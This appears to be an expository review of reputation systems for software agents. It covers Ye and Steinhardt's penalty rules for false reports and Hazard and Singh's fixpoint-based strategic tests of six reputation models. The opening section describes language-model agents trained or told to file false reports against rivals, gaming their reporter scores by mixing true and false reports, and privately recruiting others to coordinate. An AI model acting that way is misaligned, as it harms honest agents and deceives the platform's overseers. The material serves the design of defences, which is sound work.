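Ye and Steinhardt then had a very small language model check reports before the platform acted on them. Under their Checked rule, the platform checks every report and does not penalize the reporter if it rejects one. Under Backfire, the platform removes any agent whose report it rejects, even if the report was an honest mistake.

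RepVote gives each reporter a score instead. It uses the Beta rule with two imaginary valid reports and one imaginary false one, a Beta(2, 1) prior:

reporter's score = (2 + valid) / (3 + valid + false)

A new reporter therefore starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to the reported agent's suspicion total, and the platform runs a check only when that total reaches 2/3. After the check, it updates the scores of everyone who contributed and resets the total. A newcomer can trigger a check alone, but one false report lowers its score to 1/2, and it then needs someone else's support or a second report to trigger another.

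A bad agent can keep some influence by mixing in valid reports. With one valid report for every two false ones, its score falls towards 1/3 and stays just above it. At that score, a single report can't trigger a check, but two such agents can always trigger one by reporting the same rival, as can one agent that reports the rival in two different rounds. Each check costs the platform money and gives the small model another chance to make a mistake. An agent that files at least two valid reports for each false one can stay at 2/3 and keep triggering checks with single reports indefinitely.

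Counting each false report three times as much as a valid one lowers these scores but still leaves them at a fixed level, 1/7 for the agent with two false reports in three. EscRepVote, the final version, also increases the weight with each false report, so the first counts as three, the second as six, the third as nine, and so on. The score of an agent that keeps lying at any steady rate then falls towards zero. An agent that files 300 reports can keep its score at 2/3 or above with up to 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 if false reports count triple, and only 9 under EscRepVote.

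#### What the penalties changed

Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules by plotting, round by round, the share of rule-breakers removed against the share of compliant agents wrongly removed. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 matches random removal and a higher score is better. The table shows the results for agents trained on bad data and agents explicitly told to misuse reports.

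| Rule | Social, trained | Social, told | Chatbot, trained | Chatbot, told | Fishing, trained | Fishing, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

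EscRepVote beat RepVote in ten of the twelve combinations of environment and bad agent, and came first or second in eleven. It needed less checking than the Checked rule in eight. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best rule caught the same share of rule-breakers as the naive rule but wrongly removed half as many compliant agents.

Backfire did best when bad agents lied constantly, because each lie could get the liar removed, but in one chatbot setting it did worse than chance. In the social environment, when agents were told only to win, Backfire had removed the same share of rule-breakers as EscRepVote by the end, but it had also wrongly removed about twice as large a share of compliant agents.

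The smaller gaps in the table mean little. EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the first column over eight runs, but 3.40 with the same penalty in a separate test with four runs per setting. That difference is larger than its lead over RepVote in the same column. EscRepVote's main advantage is that it never did very badly.

EscRepVote's score also no longer estimates how often a reporter is right. Suppose the platform rejects one in twenty of an honest agent's reports because the agent or the checking model made a mistake. Under RepVote, the agent's score approaches 0.95. Under EscRepVote, it is 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000, and keeps falling towards zero. Fifteen rounds are too few for this to matter, but a platform that ran for a year would end up ignoring its most active honest reporters unless old mistakes could expire.

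The escalation also applies to each agent separately. One agent needs 330 valid reports to keep its score at 2/3 after ten false ones. If ten agents each file one false report, they need only six valid reports apiece, or 60 in total. Ye and Steinhardt prove their results for a single reporter with a fixed mix of true and false reports, and they note that coordinated attacks could still defeat the rule. In rare cases, their bad agents sent private messages to try to recruit others to file reports.

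## Testing a system against an agent that manages its own score

The liars in those calculations filed a fixed mix of true and false reports, whatever their scores were. An agent that watches its own score can time its lies and do better. To measure how much harm it can do, an evaluator has to work out its best plan, which depends on its current score, its patience and what a good score is worth to it. Hazard and Singh do this with the two functions described earlier, one for the agent's next score and one for its payoff. The evaluator finds the agent's best plan at each possible score, plots the next score against the current one, and takes measurements from the plot.

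### A game of favours

Hazard and Singh used the two functions in a small game. In each round, the target decides whether to do the rater a favour, which costs the target c and is worth b to the rater. The rater updates the target's score and then returns the favour, more or less generously depending on the new score. A round is like a seller shipping an item and a buyer then paying for it. Costs ranged from 1 to 12 and benefits from 10 to 30, so both sides could usually gain from trading favours.

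The game is this small because searching for the best plan in a realistic market would take far too long, and because the effect of one target's strategy is hard to isolate in a busy market.

Some published systems specify only how scores change, so Hazard and Singh had to supply the payoffs. They tried three versions because research on eBay prices had found that the relationship between reputation and price need not be linear. In the linear version, a target with a score of 0.25 gets a quarter of the full benefit. The same target gets half when the payoff follows the square root of the score, and a sixteenth when it follows the square. Hazard and Singh call the square-root version "superlinear" because its curve lies above the straight line, and they call the squared version "sublinear". This is the reverse of normal mathematical usage.

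### Searching for the best plan

A plan is a sequence of decisions to do or refuse the favour. The program lists every plan of a certain length and adds up the target's payoffs under each, weighting a payoff t rounds from now by γᵗ, where γ is the target's discount factor. It keeps the plan with the highest total.

The length of the plans is

depth = ln(0.05) / ln(γ), rounded up,

so that the rounds inside the plan carry at least 95% of the weight of an infinite future. Each extra round doubles the number of plans. With three raters, the target has eight choices per round instead of two, because it can treat each rater differently.

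| Discount factor | Depth | Plans, one rater | Plans, three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 64 | 262,144 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16,384 | about 4 trillion |
| 0.9 | 29 | about 537 million | about 10²⁶ |
| 0.95 | 59 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ | about 10⁵³ |

The program has to repeat the search for every starting score, every discount factor, and every combination of cost and benefit. Hazard and Singh therefore stopped at a discount factor of 0.9 for one rater and 0.6 for three, and most runs went no higher than 0.8. This is a serious limit because a reputation system has the best chance of influencing patient agents.

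The evaluator needs only the first move of the best plan, because the target will think again at its next score. (The program as printed returns a variable that it never sets. The published results fit the score after the first move, which is also what the method requires.)

Much of this work is unnecessary for simple systems. Under the Beta rule, a favour followed by a refusal leaves the same record as a refusal followed by a favour. After 29 rounds there are only 30 different records, and a program that merges identical ones has to examine 465 of them in total instead of 537 million plans. This works whenever the score, or the record behind it, contains everything that matters for the future. The value U of having score r then satisfies the Bellman equation, a standard tool for planning problems:

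U(r) = the larger, over the two actions, of [payoff now + γ × U(next score)]

Hazard and Singh write down this equation but search by brute force, because brute force works for every system without analyzing its inner workings.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, solve such an equation for AI agents that sell services under identities they can cheaply replace. The agent manages two numbers, its average rating and the depth of its record. In each period it either works honestly, choosing how much quality to supply, or takes the money that clients have entrusted to it and continues from a penalised state. They prove that the equation has exactly one solution, so a program that solves it step by step will reach the same answer from any first guess. Their model also lets the agent drop a bad score by opening a new account, which a target in the favour game cannot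 do.

### Plotting the next score against the current one

Once the evaluator knows the target's best first move at every score, the update function gives the score that follows. The next-reputation function Ω maps each current score r to this next score, Ω(r). On a graph of Ω(r) against r, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. The score rises at the next update where the curve is above the diagonal and falls where it is below. The fixpoints are the scores at which the curve meets the diagonal.

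The 80% agent, which makes no choices, gives the simplest map. With a moving average that puts a weight of 0.9 on the past, its next score is on average 0.9r + 0.08, a straight line that meets the diagonal at 0.80. From a score of 0.50, the path goes up to the line at 0.53, across to the diagonal, and up to the line again at 0.557. It continues as a staircase that climbs towards 0.80 in ever smaller steps. This drawing is called a cobweb diagram.

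The slope m of the curve Ω at a fixpoint χ determines what happens to nearby scores. The University of Warwick's *One-dimensional maps* derives the rule. If the current score is χ + η, where η is a small error, the next score is approximately χ + mη. Each round multiplies the error by about m, so after n rounds it is about mⁿη.

| Slope at the fixpoint | What a small error does | An error of 0.10 after five rounds |
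|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | grows on the same side | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | shrinks on the same side | 0.06 |
| 0 | disappears almost at once | about 0 |
| −0.5 | shrinks, changing sides every round | −0.003 |
| −1.2 | grows, changing sides every round | −0.25 |

A fixpoint is therefore *attracting* if the slope is between −1 and 1, and *repelling* if it is outside that range. (A footnote in the 2009 report reverses this condition.) If the slope is exactly 1 or −1, it does not determine how nearby scores behave. For example, the curve may touch the diagonal without crossing it, so that scores approach the fixpoint from one side and leave it on the other. The University of Minnesota Duluth's *One-dimensional Maps* calls such a point semi-stable.

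The error cannot grow forever when scores have a lowest and a highest value. In a standard example from the University of Warwick, the next value is 3.2r(1 − r), where r is the current value. The fixpoint is 0.6875 and the slope there is −1.2, so the value moves away from it and ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. If the constant 3.2 is raised above roughly 3.57, the value often never repeats. A reputation score that behaved like this would reveal very little about the target, even though the target's type never changed.

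#### A target that coasts

An ordinary-looking rule can leave a system without a fixpoint. Suppose the score is again a moving average with a weight of 0.9 on the past, and the rater returns a favour in full if the updated score is at least 0.5 and otherwise not at all. The target loses 1 by doing a favour and gains 3 when it is returned.

If the target refuses, its score falls to 0.9r, which is still at least 0.5 when r is 0.556 or more. At those scores it refuses, because it still receives the full return. Below 0.556, a patient target does the favour, which raises its score to 0.9r + 0.1. The curve is above the diagonal up to 0.556, then jumps below it, so the two never meet. Starting from 0.50, the score goes to 0.55, 0.595, 0.536, 0.582, 0.524 and 0.571, and keeps moving between 0.50 and 0.60. The target gets its return every time but does its own favours only about 55% of the time.

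A less patient target in the same system, with a discount factor of 0.5, will work to reach a score of 0.5 only if its score is already above about 0.38. Below that, the reward is too far away, so the target refuses every favour and its score sinks to zero. Two raters who begin with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.3 about the same target would therefore end up disagreeing permanently.

The coasting target alternates between honesty and cheating, one of the attacks Kerr and Cohen had listed. Hazard and Singh argue that this attack succeeds when a system's scores fail to converge. They also argue that poor accuracy reveals two other attacks from the list, cheating only on valuable deals and opening new accounts. That may be true in a richer setting, but the favour game doesn't test it. Each run has a single size of favour and no new accounts, so the target cannot try either attack.

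#### Other shapes

Some curves lie entirely above the diagonal. This can happen when a system records only good experiences and scores have no upper limit, so a target can treat many customers badly and still see its score rise. Other curves lie below the diagonal everywhere except at the lowest possible score, and then every target ends up with that score.

If a curve has several fixpoints, the final score depends on the first impression. Hazard and Singh's example is a manager who dislikes being proved wrong and gives more opportunities to the new employees he expects to excel. Employees who start above the middle fixpoint rise and those who start below it fall, so each outcome seems to confirm the manager's opinion.

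Extra fixpoints are harmless if no target can reach them. An auction site that bans sellers below some score can ignore how lower scores would change. But a lost parcel or a software error could push a good seller into a range of scores they would never have entered by choice, so Hazard and Singh still prefer systems with exactly one fixpoint for each type of target.

### A perfectly patient rater as the yardstick

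A single fixpoint is useful only if it is higher for better targets, so the evaluator needs a ranking of targets that does not come from the scores. Hazard and Singh take it from the imaginary rater with unlimited patience described earlier. For a target of type θ, let V(θ) be the most this rater can earn per round in the long run:

V(θ) = the maximum, over the rater's strategies, of the limit as T → ∞ of (1/T) × (total payoff over T rounds)

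This is the same as letting the rater's discount factor approach 1, which is how a program can approximate it.

Suppose a favour costs the giver 10 and is worth 18 to the receiver. The patient rater returns favours until the target first refuses one, and stops only after returning that round's favour. A target that always cooperates earns 8 a round, worth 8/(1 − γ) in total, while one that refuses straight away gets 18 once. The target therefore cooperates if its discount factor γ is at least 10/18, or about 0.56. The rater earns 8 a round for ever from such a target and loses 10 once to a less patient one, which does not affect its long-run average. More patient targets are therefore worth at least as much to this rater, which is why ranking targets by discount factor works in the favour game.

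Using a patient rater as the benchmark makes the target's refusals easier to interpret. It also avoids a problem with greedy raters, which would cheat any target whenever the immediate gain was large enough, so their earnings would reflect their own greed more than the target's type. A patient rater also has more strategies worth using, including schedules of favours that bring gains only over many rounds, so it can reveal differences between targets that a greedy rater would miss.

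In the experiments, the patient rater is used only to produce this ranking. The target faces a different rater, which follows the rule the reputation system prescribes. The designer must also choose the patient rater's costs and benefits, and a different choice may change the ranking. Hazard and Singh gave it the same costs and benefits as everyone else. They point out that human raters are often far from economically rational, and suggest replacing the patient rater with a psychological model where people do the rating.

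### The four criteria

Let χ(θ) be the limiting score of a target of type θ, found by applying Ω repeatedly from the starting score, and let u(χ) be the payoff the system attaches to that score.

*Monotonicity* requires better targets to end with better scores. For any two types a and b,

if V(a) ≥ V(b), then u(χ(a)) ≥ u(χ(b)).

If two types are equally valuable to the patient rater, the formula applies in both directions, so their final scores must be worth the same. Hazard and Singh call a system "nondiscriminatory" if it passes only because every type ends with the same score.

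*Unambiguity* requires that, for every type, exactly one score r satisfies Ω(r) = r. The evaluator checks whether the curve crosses the diagonal between each pair of neighbouring starting scores. A coarse grid can miss a crossing, so Hazard and Singh repeated some of their runs with a finer one. The 2013 version allows an evaluator to treat an unbroken block of fixpoints as a single one. Such a block can appear when raters refuse to deal with anyone below a certain score, so scores in that region do not change. This is reasonable if the block is narrow, but treating a block from 0 to 0.4 as one score would hide a great deal of disagreement between raters.

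*Accuracy* is the average distance from the fixpoint after one update, over all possible starting scores:

error = average over r of |Ω(r) − χ| ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

The evaluator then averages this error over the types of target the system is likely to meet. A lower average is better. A flat line at χ has zero error because any mistaken belief disappears after one round.

The 2009 report instead divides by the gap between the highest and lowest values of Ω. That formula is undefined in the best case, when Ω is constant, because it divides zero by zero. The 2013 formula avoids this.

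*Convergence* requires the slope of Ω at the fixpoint to be smaller than 1 in size:

|Ω′(χ)| < 1

A slope closer to zero is better because errors shrink faster. With a slope of 0.9, an error takes 22 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its size; with 0.5 it takes four, and with 0.1 only one. The slope also indicates how quickly a system will catch up when a target changes type, provided the change is small enough for the curve to be nearly straight between the old and new fixpoints.

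If the score circles a fixpoint without settling, Hazard and Singh's 2013 version treats the system as approximately convergent and calls it Lyapunov stable. The term normally has a stricter meaning. Under the University of Minnesota Duluth's definition, for any chosen distance, a score that starts close enough to the fixpoint must stay within that distance of it. A score that always ends up swinging by 0.3 doesn't meet that standard, so an evaluator who accepts an oscillating system should report the size of the swing.

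#### Equal slopes, different accuracy

The slope describes behavior near the fixpoint, while accuracy covers the whole range of scores. Hazard and Singh compare two curves that have the same fixpoint and the same slope there. In the first, underrated targets recover quickly and overrated ones lose their excess score slowly. In the second, targets build a score slowly and use it up quickly, as Bernard Madoff did when he used a reputation built over a career to run a Ponzi scheme. Hazard and Singh prefer the first curve because it has a lower error.

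Two systems with the same slope at the fixpoint can correct large errors at different speeds. For example, both can have a fixpoint at 0.6 and halve any error smaller than 0.1, which gives them a slope of 0.5 at the fixpoint. For larger errors, the fast system moves the score to within 0.05 of the fixpoint in one round, while the slow one moves it only 0.05 closer per round.

| | Fast system | Slow system |
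|---|---|---|
| Slope at the fixpoint | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average error after one update | 0.045 | 0.215 |
| Next score after a score of 0 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Rounds for a score of 0 to come within 0.05 of 0.6 | 1 | 11 |

An evaluator who reported only the slope would rate these two equally, although a wrongly blacklisted target would wait eleven times as long in one as in the other.

Accuracy also depends on where the fixpoint is. If Ω is a straight line with slope 0.9, the error is 0.45 when the fixpoint is at 0 or 1, but about 0.23 when it is at 0.5, because no starting score is more than half the scale away from it. The system corrects mistakes equally fast in both cases. It is therefore safest to compare the accuracy of two systems when their fixpoints are close together.

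#### What the averages leave out

When outcomes are partly luck, Ω describes only the average next score, so the criteria can favour a bad system. Suppose a system forgets everything except the last task. For the 80% agent, the average next score is 0.80 whatever the current score is. Ω is therefore a flat line with a slope of 0, an error of 0 and a single fixpoint at the agent's reliability, which perfectly satisfies the criteria. But the actual score is 1 after every success and 0 after every failure, so it never settles at 0.80.

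Hazard and Singh acknowledge that noise replaces the fixpoint with a stationary process, and suggest running many simulations to estimate its average and spread. They did not need to do this for their favour game, which involves no luck. For any system with noisy outcomes, an evaluator should report the variance of the score alongside the four criteria.

### The Beta score worked by hand

Hazard and Singh calculate the Beta score slightly differently from Jøsang and Ismail:

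score = good / (good + bad + 1)

This formula adds one imaginary failure and no imaginary success, so a newcomer starts at 0 instead of 0.5. Each new outcome matters less as the record grows, so Ω would differ for every record length. Hazard and Singh therefore computed it for records of exactly ten outcomes, which gives eleven possible scores, from 0 to 10/11.

Suppose the record contains i good outcomes, so the score is i/11. If the target refuses a favour, the record grows to eleven outcomes and the score becomes i/12, which is 11/12 of what it was. If it does the favour, the score becomes (i + 1)/12. In terms of the score r, the two possibilities are

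refuse: Ω(r) = 11r/12
do the favour: Ω(r) = (11r + 1)/12

We can follow the score for several rounds by treating each new score as if it again rested on ten outcomes. If a target with eight good outcomes out of ten now refuses everything, its score falls from 0.727 to 0.667, 0.611, 0.560 and 0.513. The score halves about every eight rounds and is within 0.05 of zero after 31. If a target with two good outcomes out of ten now does every favour, its score rises from 0.182 to 0.250, 0.313, 0.370 and 0.422, and approaches 1.

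Holding the record at ten makes the system look quicker than it is. If the first target's record kept growing, the target could refuse 148 favours and still have a score just above 0.05. In general, the slope for a record of n outcomes is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.92 for ten outcomes and 0.99 for a hundred. Hazard and Singh looked at a few other lengths but report results only for ten.

Both lines are straight, so their slope of 11/12 is the convergence figure. Their average error is 11/24, or about 0.46. These figures are close to the 0.9 and 0.45 that Hazard and Singh publish for the linear version of the Beta model.

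For a target that does every favour, the curve crosses the diagonal at 1, just above the highest possible score, since ten good outcomes out of ten give only 10/11. An evaluator who looked for crossings only between the lowest and highest possible scores would find no fixpoint and wrongly conclude that the system had failed the unambiguity test.

#### Which line does the target choose?

With the linear payoff, the choice can also be worked out by hand. Doing a favour now raises the next score by 1/12, the one after by 11/12 of that, and so on. The target receives b times its score each round, so the favour is worth, in total,

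(b/12) × [1 + (11γ/12) + (11γ/12)² + …] = b / (12 − 11γ)

The target does the favour if this is more than c. The condition does not depend on the current score, so the target does favours at every score or at none. Unlike the target facing the 0.5 threshold, it never builds up its score so that it can later refuse favours.

At a discount factor of 0.8, a favour must be worth at least 3.2 times what it costs, or about 3.1 times if the record grows during the plan. Hazard and Singh mention favours that cost 10 and are worth 12, 18 or 30, which is at most 3 times the cost. This agrees with their finding that no target did any favours in the linear version and every score sank to the minimum.

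The result changes above the range Hazard and Singh searched. A favour that costs 10 and is worth 18 becomes worthwhile at a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.93, depending on whether the record grows during the plan. Less patient targets all end at 0, and more patient ones all end at 1. Hazard and Singh expected their results to hold for more patient targets unless there was an unforeseen abrupt change. Here such a change occurs just past the point where their search required too much computation.

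Whether a target does favours depends on the size of the favour as well as the target's patience. If a favour costs 2 and is worth 10, both within the ranges studied, targets with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.8 do every favour and those at 0.6 or below do none. The system then separates patient targets from impatient ones, but its slope is still 11/12, its average error is still 11/24 and each type still has one fixpoint. Of the four criteria, only monotonicity distinguishes this case from the one where every target ends at zero.

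## What the strategic test found on six reputation models

Hazard and Singh ran the same test on five published models besides Beta. They looked for models that were built on different ideas, could be reconstructed from their published descriptions, and gave agents a basis for deciding whom to deal with. This left out some designs. For example, Kerr and Cohen's Trunits needs a market where sellers influence prices, and the favour game has no prices.

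### How the six models work

The *Beta* score is the share of good outcomes, with one imaginary failure added.

The *Certainty* model starts from the same counts. *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems* (Wang and Singh, 2007) defines certainty as half the average distance between the Beta distribution that a record produces and the uniform distribution, which represents knowing nothing. The score, called belief, is the expected success rate multiplied by the certainty, so short or mixed records score low.

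Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) introduced the *Travos* model in *TRAVOS* to help software agents choose partners for joint projects. A rater estimates a potential partner's reliability with the Beta rule and calculates its confidence, the probability that the true reliability is within a chosen margin of the estimate. If confidence is too low, the rater asks others for their opinions and gives less weight to those whose past opinions proved wrong.

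Zacharia designed *Sporas*, a rule for online marketplaces, at MIT and described it in *Collaborative Reputation Mechanisms for Online Communities* (1999). Scores run from 0 to 3,000, and newcomers start at 0. Each rating moves the target's score by a fraction of the gap between the rating and the score. The fraction is larger when the rater has a high score, and a damping factor halves the fraction for targets at the very top of the range.

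In *Probabilistic Reciprocity*, each agent keeps a running balance B of the help it has received from another agent minus the help it has given. Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, sets the probability of doing a favour that costs c at

1 / (1 + exp((c − βC − B) / τ)),

where C is the average cost of a task, β sets how generous the agent is to strangers and τ how gradually its willingness changes with the balance.

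In the *Discount Factor* model, which Hazard and another pair of researchers proposed in separate versions, the score is the rater's estimate of the target's patience, expressed as a discount factor. The rater keeps a probability distribution over this factor and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. The rater returns favours in full if the estimate is high enough for both sides to profit from continued exchange, or none otherwise.

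### The published results

The figures below are approximate averages over the favour sizes and discount factors that Hazard and Singh used. The table lists the payoff curves by formula because the original labels are easy to misread.

| Model | One fixpoint per type? | Do better types score higher? | Slope at the fixpoint | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, square-root payoff | yes | yes | 0 or 0.9 | 0.4 |
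| Beta, linear or squared payoff | yes | all types end equal | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Certainty | no | no | 1 | not measurable |
| Travos | yes | the sources conflict | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sporas, square-root or linear payoff | yes | yes | about 0 | 0.3 |
| Sporas, squared payoff | yes | no | does not converge | 0.4 |
| Probabilistic Reciprocity | no | yes | does not converge | 0.2 |
| Discount Factor | yes | yes | below 0.1 | 0.02 |

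The 2013 version prints the same figures and leaves out Sporas.

### Beta and Sporas depend on the payoff curve

Beta scores collapse because the payoff is linear. As calculated earlier, a linear payoff gives a favour the same value to the target at every score, and Hazard and Singh's targets were too impatient for that value to cover the favour's cost.

With a square-root payoff, a slightly better score is worth a lot to a low scorer and little to a high scorer. The target therefore works until its score reaches some level and then coasts. For a record of ten outcomes, that level is roughly

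[b / (2c(12 − 11γ))]²,

where c is the cost of a favour, b its worth and γ the target's discount factor. If a favour costs 2 and is worth 10, a target with a discount factor of 0.8 settles near 0.61 and one with 0.5 near 0.15. More patient targets end higher, so the model passes the monotonicity test.

Hazard and Singh call a slope of 0 ideal, but it can come only from a target that does favours below some score and refuses them above it. The convergence criterion is supposed to expose this alternation between honesty and cheating. Suppose a target does the favour when it has six good outcomes out of ten and refuses when it has seven out of ten. Either way, it then has seven good outcomes out of eleven, so the measured slope is 0. If it did the same thing at both scores, the slope would be 11/12. Hazard and Singh note in the 2013 version that the best strategies against Beta build up a score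 for a while and then exploit it. If the scores were 0.01 apart instead of 1/11, the same behaviour would have a slope of about −7 and the model would fail the test, even though the score would swing by less than 0.1.

A squared payoff reverses the incentive, because improvements matter most to high scorers. Hazard and Singh report the same collapse as in the linear case, but this cannot hold for every favour size in their range. For example, if a favour costs 10 and is worth 30, a target with a discount factor of 0.8 and ten good outcomes out of ten earns about 77 over the 14 rounds of the search by doing every favour and 68 by refusing every one. It therefore has a reason to keep its perfect record. With no good outcomes out of ten, the same target would lose money by doing favours, so it refuses. The final score then depends on the first impression, and the "yes" in the table's first column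 becomes a "no".

Sporas behaved so much like Beta that Hazard and Singh were initially surprised. They attributed the similarity to both scores being linear in the quality of the interaction. In Zacharia's simulations, Sporas has an effective memory of ten ratings, so a rating from a top-scoring rater moves a low-scoring target's score about a tenth of the way towards that rating, much as in a Beta record of ten outcomes. Sporas also damps changes to high scores, which helps targets at the top exploit their position. With the same memory, the worst possible rating lowers a score of 3,000 by about 135 points, compared with 270 under an undamped rule. This may be part of why Sporas failed with the squared payoff, which makes a high score especially valuable.

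Although Zacharia says that the score converges to the true value when the ratings follow a stable pattern, it would keep fluctuating even then because the step never shrinks to zero. A target that watches its score also does not produce a stable pattern.

### Why Certainty has no single fixpoint

Under the Certainty model, targets below a critical score had no reason to change their score, and targets above it always did the favour. The belief calculation may explain this. The table applies Wang and Singh's formulas to two records of four outcomes.

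| Record | Belief now | After a favour | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 good, 2 bad | 0.147 | 0.193 | 0.145 |
| 4 good, 0 bad | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

A refusal lowers the expected success rate of the mixed record from 0.50 to 0.43. It also raises the certainty from 0.29 to 0.34, because it adds evidence and makes the record less evenly split. The two effects almost cancel, so the target can refuse favours and keep nearly the same score. With a clean record, a refusal lowers both the expected rate and the certainty, and the target loses more than a third of its belief.

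On a plot of the next score against the current one, the curve therefore runs close to the diagonal at low scores, which explains the slope of 1. A low starting score stays about the same while a high one rises, so the final score depends on the starting score. The cancellation is weaker with longer records. When a target has five good outcomes out of ten, a refusal lowers the belief by about 4% and the Beta score by 8%.

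The scores were lower still when the target faced three raters who shared information. Singh, who co-wrote the paper, also helped design the Certainty model, which did poorly in the test.

### Travos and its conflicting verdicts

The table in the 2009 report lists Travos as monotonic, but the text says it failed monotonicity because every setting led to the same fixpoint. The 2013 text says Travos meets the criterion but is "almost nondiscriminatory" because most settings led to the same fixpoint.

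Part of the conflict is about definitions, because a system that gives everyone the same score satisfies the formula for monotonicity. But the 2009 table labels the linear Beta model nondiscriminatory for this behaviour, and Travos should have a similar label. The 2013 wording is the best summary. A slope of 0.8 towards a score that carries almost no information about the target is not much use, and Hazard and Singh themselves give little weight to Travos's other good marks for this reason.

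The test also changed how Travos works. In Travos, Teacy and colleagues measure confidence with a margin on either side of the estimate, and divide the scale into five equal bins to judge whether someone's past opinions were accurate. Hazard and Singh instead used the bins to measure certainty about the target, and multiplied the payoff by the probability that the target's reliability lies in the same bin as its estimate. For a record of ten outcomes, that gives the following payoffs.

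| Good outcomes out of ten | Estimate | Probability of being in the same bin | Share of the full payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Going from five good outcomes to six does not raise the target's payoff, because the new estimate is close to the edge of its bin and the rater becomes less sure which bin is right. Going from eight to nine raises the payoff by half. A target's effort therefore depends on where the bin edges are as well as on its patience. Hazard and Singh offer another explanation for the shared fixpoint, that Travos amplifies small numbers of observations when it rescales the information raters pass on.

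Most of the runs had a single rater, so they did not test how well Travos filters out bad opinions. In simulations by Teacy and colleagues, a buyer estimated the reliability of 101 sellers from the reports of twenty sources. When half or all of the sources lied, Travos's average error was never larger than that of a Beta system that discards outlying opinions. Every seller had a fixed success probability, though Teacy and colleagues say it is often unsafe to assume that behaviour stays the same.

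### Why Probabilistic Reciprocity oscillates

The target's balance rises by 18 when it does the rater a favour worth 18, and falls by 10 when the rater returns a favour at a cost of 10. One favour from the target therefore offsets nearly two from the rater, and a target that does five favours in every nine rounds can keep its balance level.

The balance doesn't settle, because a single favour is large compared with the range over which the rater's willingness changes. The probability that the rater returns a favour rises from 10% to 90% as the balance rises by 4.4τ, which is only 3.3 points with Sen's τ of 0.75. When the balance is just below this range, the target does a favour that raises it far above the range, where the rater will almost certainly return the next favour whatever the target does. The target then refuses favours until the balance falls below the range again. Hazard and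 Singh found a negative slope with a magnitude far above 1 in every case. They give no values for β or τ, and a larger τ would make the willingness change more gradually.

The model can also leave targets stuck. When a favour cost 10 and was worth only 12, targets with a very low balance stopped getting favours and had too little to gain from earning their way back. Since nobody acted, their balances didn't change, and every balance in that range was a fixpoint. The model's average error of 0.2 is lower than Beta's, but it measures the distance to a point that the balance keeps jumping over.

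Sen had tested the rule against selfish agents that ask for help and never give any. With a cautious β of 0.5, agents using the rule outperformed the selfish ones until about 80% of the population was selfish. With a β of 2, the selfish agents did better in every mix. The selfish agents did not plan ahead, so these simulations could not show the cycle that a calculating target produces.

### Why the Discount Factor model learns so fast

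In this model, a single action can rule out a large part of the scale. For a favour that costs 10 and is worth 18, the dividing line is a discount factor of about 0.56, as in the earlier example. If the target does the favour, the rater concludes that the target's discount factor is above 0.56, and if it refuses, that it is below. A rater with no prior opinion moves at once to 0.78 or 0.28. A rater with a mistaken opinion also moves to the side of 0.56 that the action indicates, so the old opinion has little influence on the new score and the curve is almost flat. Hazard and Singh add that a target cannot credibly keep up a false reputation, because it would have to act against its own interest.

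One size of favour can only sort targets into those who do it and those who don't. Targets with discount factors of 0.60 and 0.95 both do this favour, so the rater needs favours of other sizes to tell them apart. Hazard and Singh concede that the model adapts less easily than some others to a continuous range of behaviour.

The fast learning depends on the target being rational. The 80% agent always tries but fails a fifth of its tasks for lack of ability. A rater who takes each success as proof of a discount factor above 0.56 and each failure as proof of one below it soon has contradictory evidence. The rater has to allow for error, which makes each observation move the score less. In their 2011 paper on discount factors, Hazard and Singh say a rater should excuse a broken commitment only if it has reason to think the signal is noisy. They also assume that an agent's trustworthiness changes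 slowly and that raters can compare one agent's gains and losses with another's.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The test suits the winner, the Discount Factor model, unusually well because targets in the favour game differ only in patience, the benchmark ranks them by patience, and the model's score is an estimate of patience. Hazard and Singh acknowledge that this model's designers had moral hazard in mind more than the other models' designers did, and call the result unsurprising. The other models' poor performance against a rational target is still informative, and Kerr and Cohen had already found that cheaters could exploit Beta, Travos and Certainty. The result gives no reason to prefer the Discount Factor model where ability determines the outcomes.

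The game also involves no luck, which puts the models that average at a disadvantage. Beta, Travos and Certainty update slowly after each outcome, partly so that a few accidents don't distort the score. Without accidents, averaging only slows them down, and a rule can jump to a new score after one action without being misled by chance.

The last two columns of the results table, slope and average error after one update, give nearly the same information for three of the models. If the curve is a straight line with slope m, the average error is m/4 when the fixpoint is in the middle of the scale and m/2 when it is at either end. Travos fits the first formula, with a slope of 0.8 and an error of 0.2, and linear Beta fits the second, with 0.92 and 0.46. The Discount Factor model's slope of just under 0.1 gives an error of about 0.02. The columns give separate information only where the curve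 bends, as with Sporas, whose slope is close to 0 while its error is 0.3.

This also shows that the published figures use the accuracy formula printed in 2013. Under the 2009 formula, the slope of a straight line cancels out, and an almost flat line gets an error of at least 0.25 rather than the published 0.02.

#### Memory, patience and payoffs

Beta's slope of 0.9 holds only for records of ten outcomes, where an error takes about 27 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its size. With records of a hundred outcomes, it takes about 234. The figures for Travos and Certainty would also change with record length, because both models count old outcomes as fully as new ones, but those for Sporas would not, because its memory is fixed. Hazard and Singh warn that designers should use systems without fading "with caution", because an old target can hardly change its score.

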